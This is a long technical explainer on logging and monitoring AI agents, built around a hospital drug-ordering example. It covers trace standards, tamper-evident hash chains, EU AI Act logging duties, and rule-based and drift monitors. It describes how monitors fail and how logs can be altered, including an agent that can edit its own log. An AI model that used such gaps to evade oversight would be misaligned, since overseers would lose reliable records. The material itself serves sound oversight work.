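An agent and the service it calls usually write separate traces. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the database company Greptime, describes how this happens with the Model Context Protocol. The agent's program starts one trace, the tool server starts another, and nothing in either record connects them. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the agent's program sends its trace identifier and current span identifier with the call, and the server records its own span as a child of the agent's span.

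In the pharmacy case, an investigator could use a shared trace identifier to match the ordering service's record of the rejection to the agent's span within seconds.

However, both sides have to cooperate. The pharmacy would need to record spans and agree to share them, and the connecting software would have to forward the identifiers. Software that discards error messages might discard the identifiers too, and the investigator would then have to match the two traces by time.

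### Renamed fields and the current status

The conventions for AI have changed with almost every release. According to Greptime, version 1.37 reorganised how conversations are recorded, 1.38 added details of tool calls and a format for quality scores, and 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol. Version 1.40 added document retrieval and cached tokens, and 1.41 added reasoning tokens and predefined workflows.

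Some of these changes lose detail. Before version 1.37, recording software wrote a separate event for every message in a conversation. Long conversations produced many small events that were hard to search, so OpenTelemetry replaced them with a few combined fields. These fields keep the messages in order, but OpenTelemetry's published examples don't include a time for each message. Investigators have to use the spans to work out how long the model waited between two messages.

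Other changes rename or remove fields. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of attributes, includes these:

| Old field | Replacement |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system` | `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` |
| `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
| `gen_ai.prompt` | None |
| `gen_ai.completion` | None |

A renamed field can make a monitor fail, just as it did the pharmacy order. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` exceeds a limit. If the agent's software writes the new name after an update, the monitor has no value to compare with the limit, so the alarm never sounds, and nothing in the log looks wrong.

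The project has tried to prevent sudden breaks of this kind. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* advise that recording software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep writing the old fields unless the operator changes a setting to switch to the latest version. This protects existing monitors, but two agents in the same hospital may then use different names for the same thing.

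Developers then have to support both the old and new fields. Drupal's *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions* proposes that an add-on to the Drupal web publishing system write the new fields alongside its own older ones, then remove the older ones in a later major version. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that gathers and forwards monitoring data, gained a component for normalising AI telemetry, which suggests that the incoming data varies.

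The conventions have also moved to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the project's website, directs readers there and warns that the old page is no longer maintained. Datadog dates the move to June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, explains that the move lets the AI conventions change on their own schedule. Wang found that, as of 21 August 2026, the repository still listed their status as "Development" and had no official release. OpenTelemetry's notice gives no release number either. For now, anyone who adopts the conventions should record which version they used and expect to update their monitors.

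### The failed order in two formats

Suppose the hospital has a gateway between the connecting software and the ordering service, and the gateway records the rejection in both formats. The old field name is `drug_code`. As a Common Base Event, the record would look like this, although a complete one would also give each component's location and type:

```xml
<CommonBaseEvent version="1.0.1"
    creationTime="2026-10-05T08:14:07Z" severity="40"
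    msg="Order rejected: unknown field drug_code">
  <contextDataElements name="request" type="string">
    <contextValue>4417</contextValue>
  </contextDataElements>
  <reporterComponentId component="order-gateway"/>
  <sourceComponentId component="ordering-service"/>
  <situation categoryName="RequestSituation">
    <situationType xsi:type="RequestSituation"
        reasoningScope="EXTERNAL"
        situationQualifier="REQUEST COMPLETED"
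        successDisposition="UNSUCCESSFUL"/>
  </situation>
</CommonBaseEvent>
```

The OpenTelemetry version below is a simplified view of a span. It assumes that the connecting software forwards the trace identifier.

```
name              execute_tool place_order
trace_id          7c1e4b...   (the whole task)
parent_span_id    52d09a...   (the agent's own span for this call)
start_time        08:14:06.812
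end_time          08:14:07.003
status            Error
service.name      order-gateway
attributes
  gen_ai.operation.name    execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name         place_order
  error.type               invalid_request
```

The two records preserve different facts.

| Fact | Common Base Event | OpenTelemetry span |
|---|---|---|
| The order failed | Yes | Yes |
| The gateway reported it | Yes | Yes |
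| The ordering service rejected it | Yes | No, only the tool's name |
| It belonged to this agent's task | Only if someone can match request 4417 to the task | Yes |
| The call took 191 milliseconds | No | Yes |
| The unknown field was `drug_code` | Yes, in free text | No, unless the gateway adds free text |
| The drug and the dose | No | No, unless someone opts in |
| The connecting software discarded the error | No | No |

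The Common Base Event identifies the component at fault better than OpenTelemetry does, because it has a field for the source. OpenTelemetry's conventions list a server address for model calls, but a developer would have to add one for tool calls. OpenTelemetry is better at showing where in the agent's task the failure occurred. In the older Common Base Event, that depends on which identifiers the reporter includes.

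Neither format has a structured field for the most useful fact for diagnosis, the name `drug_code`, which would lead an engineer straight to the outdated connecting software. That name can appear only in free text. OpenTelemetry calls for error classes with few possible values so that operators can count errors of each kind, and including specific field names would defeat that purpose. A program could therefore count the rejected orders in either format, but a person or a language model would have to read the message to learn why the pharmacy rejected them.

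The last row of the table needs a second record, the agent's own span for the same tool call, which would contain no error. A simple search could then find every call for which the gateway recorded a failure and the agent did not. These mismatches would suggest a fault in the software between the gateway and the agent. Without the gateway's record, the log would show a successful order in either format.

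### A schema for security logs

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, which Amazon Web Services, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022, addresses the same problem for security teams. These teams need to search logs from many vendors' products together. The framework sorts events into numbered classes, such as API activity or authentication, and specifies which attributes each class requires. The failed drug order would probably be an API activity event with the status "Failure".

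Its classes play a similar role to IBM's situations but are more numerous and more specific. Here too, each event includes details of the product that reported it. The framework doesn't organise an agent's work into a tree of model calls and tool calls, so it is better suited to finding out who accessed the ordering service than why an agent gave a false answer.

The schema does handle extra data well. An event can include an "unmapped" section for data that fits none of the schema's fields, as well as the original record in raw form. A program that converted the pharmacy's rejection could put `drug_code` in the unmapped section. An investigator could find it there later, even though no common search would cover it.

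### ISO/IEC 24970 and the draft EN 18229-1

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, sets out what a log should contain and leaves the format to developers. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview from the German association for electrical engineering, describes the draft standard clause by clause.

Under the draft, three kinds of activity trigger logging: routine operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by people. When something goes wrong, the log should include:

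- the error's code, message, severity and impact, and the state of the system around it
- the operation that failed, any retries, and any fallback that the system used
- whether the system notified the user or escalated the problem, and how it recovered
- times, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identifiers.

An annex to the draft standard contains an information model, a sample data structure that developers can adapt. The draft doesn't require a fixed schema, and the logging component can be software, hardware or a mixture. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and write logs that no single program can read.

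The list also covers how the system responds to an error, whereas OpenTelemetry's list of AI attributes has no fields for retries, fallbacks or notifying the user. In the pharmacy case, the draft would call for a record of the rejected order and of what the ward was told about it. Those two entries would contradict each other, and even a simple monitor could detect the contradiction.

That benefit depends on the connecting software recording the rejection. The draft may help more at an earlier stage, because a developer who works through the list has to decide what the software should do when an order fails, and might discover that it currently does nothing.

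The European draft standard EN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and links it to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs. As VDE describes it, the draft covers how providers choose which events to log, what the companies using a system should monitor, and what the instructions for use must explain. It also distinguishes changes inside the system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. The pharmacy's renamed field would presumably count as a change in the environment, although the hospital could log it only if someone reported it or a monitor detected it.

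Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that there are two documents because ISO and the European standards body CEN have a 1991 agreement to avoid duplicating work. ISO writes the technical standard, and CEN fits it to European law. The European standard will include an annex that maps its clauses to the AI Act. Once the EU has accepted the standard, a company that follows it can be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

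Neither document was final in early June 2026. The cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) shows that members voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. On 5 June, Smith reported that the ISO/IEC draft had reached the final draft stage, the last before publication, and that EN 18229-1 was at an earlier stage, open to comment from national bodies. ISO may have published its standard since then, and the final text may differ from the draft that VDE describes. Developers should check ISO's catalogue before building a logging system around the draft.

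### Whether a common format is worth the trouble

A common format becomes more useful as the number of systems to compare grows. A hospital with one agent and one log gains little from it. If the hospital buys a second agent from another vendor, the same monitor can check both, and engineers don't have to learn new field names. If the pharmacy also records spans, an investigator can follow an order across both organisations.

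The evidence for these gains comes mostly from reasoning and from people with a commercial interest. Greptime calls building on OpenTelemetry's conventions "a reasonable bet", and Wang recommends adopting them while tracking versions. Both publish on the websites of companies whose products work with the conventions, and neither measures whether a common format helps people find faults faster. Wang also cautions that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means, and that moving to another product can still require changes to searches and custom fields.

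The problems caused by version changes are manageable if operators test for them. A hospital can run a known failure through the system after each update and check that the alarm still sounds. It can also record the schema version with each event, so that programs reading the log can use the right field names.

Converting a log to a common format can lose detail that is hard to recover afterwards, because the converter has to decide what each entry means and may get it wrong or drop what doesn't fit. For example, OpenTelemetry has fields for the score that an evaluator gives to a model's answer. According to its documentation, a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, so it also provides a separate text label. If a converter keeps the number and drops the label, later readers can't tell which was meant. Keeping the original record beside the converted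 one avoids this, but requires more storage and creates another copy of any sensitive data.

A tidy record can also look more complete than it is. When the error field is empty, the operation may have succeeded, the recording software may have missed the error, or nobody may have written code to fill the field in. Someone reading a dashboard will usually assume the operation succeeded. Greptime describes a rule for token counts that is worth applying more widely. Software that can't easily obtain a count should leave the field out rather than guess. Readers then need to treat a missing value as unknown, not zero.

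For drug orders, the hospital could go further and count an order as placed only when the event contains the pharmacy's order number. The hospital would have to define a field for this number, because OpenTelemetry's conventions are meant to work for every kind of tool and don't include one.

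## Keeping logs complete and protected from change

An order number in a log is good evidence only if nobody inserted it afterwards. A diagnoser also needs to know whether entries are missing or out of order. A technique that protects against one of these problems may not protect against the others.

| Property | Meaning | Measures that help | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | The log contains every event it was meant to record | Numbering events at their source, regular "still running" entries | Code that never records an event leaves no gap in the numbers |
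| Unaltered | Every entry is as its author wrote it | Hash chains, append-only storage | The entry may have been wrong from the start |
| Correctly ordered | The sequence of entries matches the sequence of events | Synchronised clocks, counters, parent identifiers | Entries can arrive late |
| True | Each entry matches what happened | Comparison with a record from another source | The other source can be wrong too |

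### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different value, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. A hash chain uses such a function, H, to tie each log entry to all the entries before it. If eᵢ is entry number i and hᵢ is its hash, then

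hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where h₀ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose the hospital's gateway keeps its log this way and writes three entries about the failed order. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

1. The gateway writes "order 4417 received". It hashes this text together with the starting value, 0000, and stores the result, 9c41.
2. It writes "order 4417 rejected: unknown field drug_code", hashes this with 9c41 and stores 27be.
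3. It writes "reply to 4417 passed to connecting software", hashes this with 27be and stores e05a.

Someone later changes the middle entry to "order 4417 accepted". An auditor who repeats the calculation from the start gets these results:

| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed hash | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order received | 9c41 | 9c41 | Yes |
| Order accepted | 27be | b31d | No |
| Reply passed on | e05a | 6f88 | No |

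The third entry fails even though nobody has changed its text, because its hash depends on the one before it. If the auditor restarts the calculation from the stored value 27be, the third entry matches again, which narrows the change down to the middle entry. The auditor can't tell from the hashes who changed that entry or what it originally said. To recover the original wording, the hospital needs another copy of the log.

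### Why the newest hash must be kept elsewhere

A person who can edit the entries can usually edit the hashes too. After changing the middle entry, they could replace 27be with b31d and e05a with 6f88, and every line would match. They could also delete the third entry, since the first two form a valid chain on their own.

An auditor can detect both tricks by comparing the end of the chain with an earlier copy of the newest hash, e05a. The gateway should therefore regularly send the newest hash and the number of entries to someone who can't edit the log, such as the pharmacy or an outside auditor. One hash is enough to protect the whole history, because it depends on every earlier entry. An intruder can still rewrite entries written since the last copy, which may span almost ten minutes if the gateway sends a copy every ten minutes.

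An append-only store lets users add entries but not overwrite or delete them before a set date. It can therefore prevent tampering and preserve the original text, whereas a hash chain only reveals tampering. Its effectiveness depends on who controls it, and it offers little protection against the agent's developers if they can change its settings or delete the entire account.

A Merkle tree makes it cheaper to check individual entries. The logging software hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. With four entries, the tree looks like this:

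```
              root = H(a, b)
             /              \
      a = H(k1, k2)     b = H(k3, k4)
       /       \         /       \
      k1       k2       k3       k4
```

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the hospital supplies the entry and the values k1 and b. The auditor computes k2, then a, then the root, and compares the root with a copy obtained earlier. The pharmacy could check the entry about its own rejection this way without seeing other patients' orders. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes. With a simple chain, an auditor who has only the newest hash also needs every later entry.

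Similar proofs can show that today's log is yesterday's log with entries added at the end. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees for both kinds of proof. A dishonest log keeper could still give different roots to different auditors, so the auditors need to compare roots.

### An intact log with a false entry

Suppose the agent's log has a hash chain, the pharmacy holds the newest hash, and the entries are in an append-only store. The false line "status: ok" would still pass every check, because nobody altered it after the agent wrote it. A digital signature wouldn't help either, because it would prove only that the agent's software wrote the line.

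The chain would still help an investigator a little by ruling out that someone had later changed a recorded failure to a success. The investigator could then concentrate on why the software recorded a success.

Because the storage is append-only, the hospital can't replace the false line and has to correct it by adding a later entry that refers to it. Any program that counts successful orders must then check for corrections, or it will keep counting the false line.

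### Who writes the log

Testing whether an entry is true requires a record from another source. For a tool call there are usually three possible writers.

| Writer | Can record | Cannot record | Entry in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | What the model received, wrote and attempted | Anything lost before it reached the agent | "status: ok" |
| A gateway on the tool calls | Requests and replies as they pass through | Calls that take another route | Rejection, unknown field `drug_code` |
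| The ordering service | Whether it created an order | Requests that never arrived | No order, and a rejected request |

Only the agent's log records the model's reasoning and abandoned attempts, but it is also the log most exposed to the agent's faults. If the agent can run commands on the machine that holds the log, it may be able to edit the file, so the logging software should send entries to a store for which the agent has no password.

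A gateway avoids these problems for the traffic it relays, and the hospital can run one without the pharmacy's cooperation. Its log can still be wrong, because some services report an error in the body of a reply whose status code indicates success. A gateway that records only the code would then log a success, just as the agent did.

The ordering service has the best evidence of whether the order exists, but the pharmacy controls that evidence and may have its own faults to hide. To reduce this problem, the service signs each reply, including rejections, and the gateway stores the signed copy as a receipt. The hospital can't forge a receipt without the pharmacy's key, so the pharmacy can't plausibly deny having sent one.

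For most operators, the gateway's log is probably the best one to add first, because it records both sides of the exchange and they can add it without anyone else's permission. They could later compare it with the service's own records to find calls that bypassed the gateway.

### Clocks that disagree

Combining logs from several machines can put events in the wrong sequence if the machines' clocks disagree. Suppose the gateway forwards the order at 08:14:06.812 and receives the rejection at 08:14:07.003. The pharmacy's clock is slow, so its log shows the order arriving at 08:14:04.900 and the rejection leaving at 08:14:04.915. If an investigator sorts the entries by time, the pharmacy appears to reject the order almost two seconds before the gateway sends it.

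The four times are enough to estimate the error. Call them t₁ (sent), t₂ (arrived), t₃ (answered) and t₄ (answer received). The pharmacy's clock differs from the gateway's by about

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2 = (−1.912 − 2.088) / 2 = −2.000 seconds.

The Network Time Protocol, which most computers use to set their clocks, relies on the same calculation. The calculation assumes that the request and the reply took equally long to travel. Here they took 0.176 seconds in total, so the estimate can be wrong by at most half of that, 0.088 seconds.

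When events are closer together than this, timestamps can't show their order. The parent identifiers in OpenTelemetry's spans can help, since they show which operation started which. Programs can also attach a counter to every message. The receiver raises its own counter above the number it received, so an effect always has a higher number than its cause. A hash chain does not solve the problem, because it preserves the order in which entries reached the log, and a delayed entry can be added after entries for later events.

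### Sampling and dropped events

Many operators store only a sample of traces to save money. If they keep each trace independently with probability p, the chance of keeping at least one of k failures is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, if ten drug orders fail, the log has about a 10% chance of containing any of them.

A better method for finding faults is to wait until a task has finished, then keep every trace that contains an error and a sample of the rest. This method still depends on who writes the log. The agent's record of the failed order contains no error, so software that checked only that record would probably discard the trace. If it also had the gateway's record, it would keep the trace.

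Logs also lose events by accident. Recording software usually holds events in memory and sends them in batches, so a crash destroys any events not yet sent. When traffic is heavy and the queue fills up, the software typically drops events so that the agent doesn't have to wait. Losses are most likely during a crash or an overload, when investigators most need the log.

If the central store builds the hash chain from the events that reach it, the chain will be valid even if some events were lost on the way. The source should therefore number each event before sending it. An auditor who finds numbers 81, 82 and 84 then knows that event 83 is missing. Losing the final events leaves no gap in the numbers, so the source should also report its latest number at regular intervals, even when there are no new events.

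For the most important operations, the hospital could make logging fail-closed, holding each order until the store confirms that it has saved the entry.

### Privacy and storage cost

Data protection law can require an organisation to delete personal data, which is difficult if the log can't change. A hospital can encrypt each patient's details with a different key, keep them in a separate store, and put only a hash of the encrypted text in the permanent log. When the hospital deletes a patient's key, that patient's details become unreadable but the log's hash chain stays valid. Hashing the unencrypted details would be risky because there are few enough drugs and doses that someone could hash every combination and look for a match.

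The hospital can also reduce the risk by limiting what it keeps. According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls for storing logs long term only when they are needed for legal or regulatory purposes, and for rules on who may read, write or delete them.

The text of conversations takes up most of the space. An agent usually sends the entire conversation to the model again at every step. If each step adds c kilobytes and the log stores every input in full, n steps require

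c(1 + 2 + … + n) = cn(n + 1)/2 kilobytes.

If the full accumulated text is stored at every step, the log of a 50-step task that adds 2 kilobytes per step takes up 2,550 kilobytes. Storing each new piece of text once and referring to it afterwards takes about 100 kilobytes. A SHA-256 hash adds only 32 bytes per entry, so protecting a log takes very little space compared with storing its content.

### What the EU AI Act requires

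The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Some fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the pharmacy case, the hospital would be the deployer.

| Provision | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
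| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, and report risks and serious incidents |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logging that can record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

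Engineers have to decide what this means for other systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, suggests that a log of every model call can serve all three purposes. It also recommends keeping records of training runs and dataset versions, so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour to the data behind it.

Both parties must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduce the law's text, both allow other laws, especially on data protection, to set a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

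None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and postponed them. They had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

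A system already on the market before the date the duties start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, but it allows the Commission to limit Articles 12 and 19 for medical devices and some other products where their own laws give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26, so a hospital's duty to keep logs would remain.

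The ward's ordering agent may not be high-risk. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger health, as a missing drug order could. But to be high-risk, the agent would also have to be a regulated product or part of one, and ordering software may not qualify.

### What the Act leaves open

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require an independent recorder, so a high-risk system may write its own log, and the provider and deployer may store it. The articles specify no log format, clock accuracy or limit on sampling, and they don't mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, and a regulator might interpret that duty as covering logs.

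The hospital could therefore meet its retention duty under Article 26 by storing "status: ok" for six months. The provider would find it harder to show that it had met Article 12, because a log that omits every rejected order is of little use for identifying risks, which is one of the purposes listed there. The Act leaves providers, standards bodies and regulators to decide how much detail is enough.

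*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues for a demanding interpretation of Article 12, under which logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For the ward, a log that met this standard might include who was supposed to confirm that the drug had arrived, which would help explain why nobody noticed the missing order until noon. However, Article 12 does not mention this information, and recording how staff work would raise privacy problems.

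Another gap is the lack of access to other organisations' records. The retention duties cover logs that the high-risk system generates and that the provider or deployer controls. The pharmacy's record of the rejected request would probably meet neither condition. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty for companies that build on another firm's model, which may be unable to obtain the technical information they need to show compliance.

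Contracts can fill part of this gap. Article 25, as the Omnibus amended it, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are mostly exempt. If the agent were high-risk and the ordering service counted as a supplier, the agreement could require the pharmacy to keep rejected requests for as long as the hospital keeps the agent's log. Otherwise the pharmacy might delete them after a month, and the false record could be the only one left of the order for the next five months.

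## Detecting that something is wrong

A gateway can record the rejected order perfectly without anyone noticing the rejection. To detect it, a program has to compare the records with a standard for what they should contain. The main kinds of detector differ in where that standard comes from.

| Detector | Input | Computation | Output | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Events with times and fields | Comparison with a written rule | Satisfied, violated or not yet known | Faults that no rule covers |
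| Unfamiliarity and uncertainty measures | One input, or the model's scores for it | Distance from the training data, or disagreement between repeated answers | A score for each input | Confident mistakes on familiar inputs |
| Drift tests | A recent batch of data and a reference batch | Difference between the two distributions | A distance or a probability for the batch | Isolated faults |
| Classifiers and model-based judges | An agent's text and actions | Scoring by a trained or prompted model | A score, sometimes with reasons | False statements that fit the rest of the text |
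| Outcome checks | The system's answers and what later happened | Comparison of the two | A mismatch or an error rate | Cases that nobody has followed up yet |

### A rule with a deadline

Rules suit faults that someone can describe in advance. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, give a template for rules that require a timely response:

G(C → F[0, Δt] R).

G means "always", and F[0, Δt] means "at some point within the next Δt", so whenever C holds, R must hold within Δt. The formula is written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how signals may change over time.

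The hospital could use this template to require a pharmacy receipt within 60 seconds for every order that the agent reports. For each order i, the rule is

G(reported(i) → F[0, 60 s] receipt(i)).

The term receipt(i) should mean "the monitor holds a receipt for order i", which stays true once the receipt has arrived. The pharmacy normally accepts an order before the agent reports it, so the receipt usually arrives before the report. If receipt(i) meant "a receipt is arriving now", the monitor would not count the earlier receipt and would raise a false alarm for most successful orders.

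In the pharmacy case, the monitor would go through these steps.

1. At 08:14:10, the agent tells the ward that it has placed order 4417. The monitor looks for a matching receipt, finds none and starts a 60-second timer.
2. While the timer runs, the monitor has no verdict, because a receipt could still arrive.
3. At 08:15:10, the timer runs out and the monitor reports a violation.

A pharmacist could then enter the order by hand, hours before the nurse's call at noon. The monitor needs no information about the renamed field, so it would also catch an order that the network had lost. Someone would still have to find out which fault had occurred.

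The rule would miss an order that the agent omitted and never mentioned, because nothing would start the timer. It would also accept a receipt for the wrong dose unless the monitor compared the doses. If one receipt in 1,000 takes longer than the 60-second deadline, a hospital with 2,000 orders a day will get about two false alarms daily. A longer deadline would cause fewer false alarms but delay every true one.

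### Rules in vehicles and aircraft

Yang and Wang's system, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), turns rules of this kind into small programs that check an AI component's inputs and outputs. They tested it in a driving simulator on YOLOv4, a neural network that detects objects in camera images. Their rule required the network's confidence to exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for any object it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of the car.

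The test had 100 ordinary runs and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult runs, the network failed the requirement without warning, and FAME detected 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one of these runs, the car turned into low sun and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking had vanished without leaving the area. FAME raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs and used less than 0.1% of the processor time the network needed.

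In both failures that FAME missed, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects the network had classified as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator can supply the true label, but a car on the road would need another source, such as a second sensor.

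The 93.5% figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous situations of all kinds FAME would catch, because Yang and Wang counted failures by the same requirement that the monitor checks. With only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. They report no false-alarm rate for the difficult runs, where borderline cases are most likely. Even for the ordinary runs, the upper limit of their confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 3.6%, or about one run in 28, which would mean a lot of unnecessary braking.

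*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) uses simulations to set the thresholds in such rules. The system studied is a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway, using images from a camera on the wing. SYSAI, NASA's analysis tool, runs the system repeatedly in a flight simulator and builds a statistical model of the conditions in which it fails. It places many of its new runs near the suspected boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where runs are most informative. Engineers then write the results into rules for R2U2, a monitor that runs on the aircraft.

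He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, list 28 of these rules, including the following:

- An aircraft near the right edge of the runway must not keep pointing further right for an extended time, for example ten seconds.
- The network's position estimates must not jump around, and they must not stay frozen.
- The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30, because the network learned from images taken at 9:00 and the aircraft's afternoon shadow confuses it.

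The rules tolerate short lapses, since the monitor would otherwise raise too many false alarms. In the simulations, a speck of dirt on the camera lens did little harm in most parts of the image, but near the horizon and the front wheel it could make the system fail. To avoid needless alarms, the monitor gives more weight to dirt in those regions and checks whether it persists. This is a promising way to choose rules, but all of the work took place in a simulator, and neither paper gives detection or false-alarm rates.

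### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain answers

Rules can't cover a fault that nobody has imagined, so other detectors look for signs that a model is outside the conditions it was trained on or that its answer is unreliable. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys such detectors for vehicles, drones and robots.

- An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images, rebuilds each new image. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt version suggests an unfamiliar input.
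- Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times with random parts switched off. Widely differing answers suggest that the model is uncertain.
- A consistency check looks for implausible changes, such as an object that keeps appearing and disappearing between video frames.
- A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, tests whether the model's answer fits measured distances.

The simplest way to detect an error is to check the confidence score that a model attaches to its answer, but neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers. Running the model many times on the same input gives a better estimate of uncertainty, but may take too long in a moving car.

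Ferreira and colleagues point out that a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones, so they recommend judging a monitor by the wrong answers it catches. They also note that some errors matter less than others, since a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may still drive correctly. Their survey found conflicting experimental results and no method that was clearly best. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, several methods performed much worse than their original papers had suggested.

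In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues accept that monitors often have to use indirect signals, because nobody can observe whether the system's outputs are correct while it runs. They suggest testing a monitor by checking that it raises an alarm when given artificially altered data. This test is easy to run, but it only shows that the monitor detects alterations.

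A clinical laboratory that uses a neural network to help find traces of leukaemia cells has run an autoencoder-style check on live samples. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* reports the first six months of monitoring. Of 874 samples, 26 (about 3%) had a reconstruction error above the limit. The laboratory treats alerts as a sign of drift only if at least five samples from one day deviate in the same direction, which never happened. Most of the alerts concerned unusual individual samples.

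None of these measures would help much in the pharmacy case, because the ward's request was ordinary and the model's confidence would likely be high.

### A drift statistic

Drift tests compare batches, so they can find changes that are invisible in any single case. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a common choice for a single numerical quantity. Let F_ref(x) be the share of values in an older reference batch that are at most x, and F_new(x) the same share in a recent batch. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

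D = maxₓ |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|.

D is 0 if the two distributions match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

The hospital could apply the test to the duration of each call to the ordering service. Suppose 4% of last month's calls finished within 200 milliseconds, but 96% of today's did, because the service rejects an order faster than it processes one. The gap at 200 milliseconds is 0.92, so D is at least 0.92. With 100 calls in each batch, D would exceed about 0.19 by chance only 5% of the time. The renamed field would therefore trigger an alarm even though the test doesn't use error messages, but so would a faster server at the pharmacy.

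False alarms add up across monitored quantities just as they do across an agent's steps. With 34 independent tests and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is about 83%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the overall chance at 5% or less but makes each test less sensitive.

*AEGIS*, a study of a system for supervising medical AI after release, measured how much data a test needs to detect a change in the patient population. It applied corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to 34 patient features to distinguish one hospital's patients from another's. The AUROC was 0.82 with batches of 25 patients and reached 1.00 with batches of 100 or more. At the lower of two alarm thresholds, the test raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital and detected every shifted batch of at least 500 patients. A clinic that sees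 20 patients a day would need 25 days to fill a batch of that size.

Monitors can also test a model's answers for drift. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes cumulative-sum charts for AI tools that read chest X-rays. Each chart adds up small deviations from the expected rate of positive findings, so a persistent change eventually crosses the alarm limit, while isolated deviations fade. The charts adjust for patients' age and sex, but other changes in the mix of patients could still look like a change in the tool.

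### Whether drift alarms predict lost accuracy

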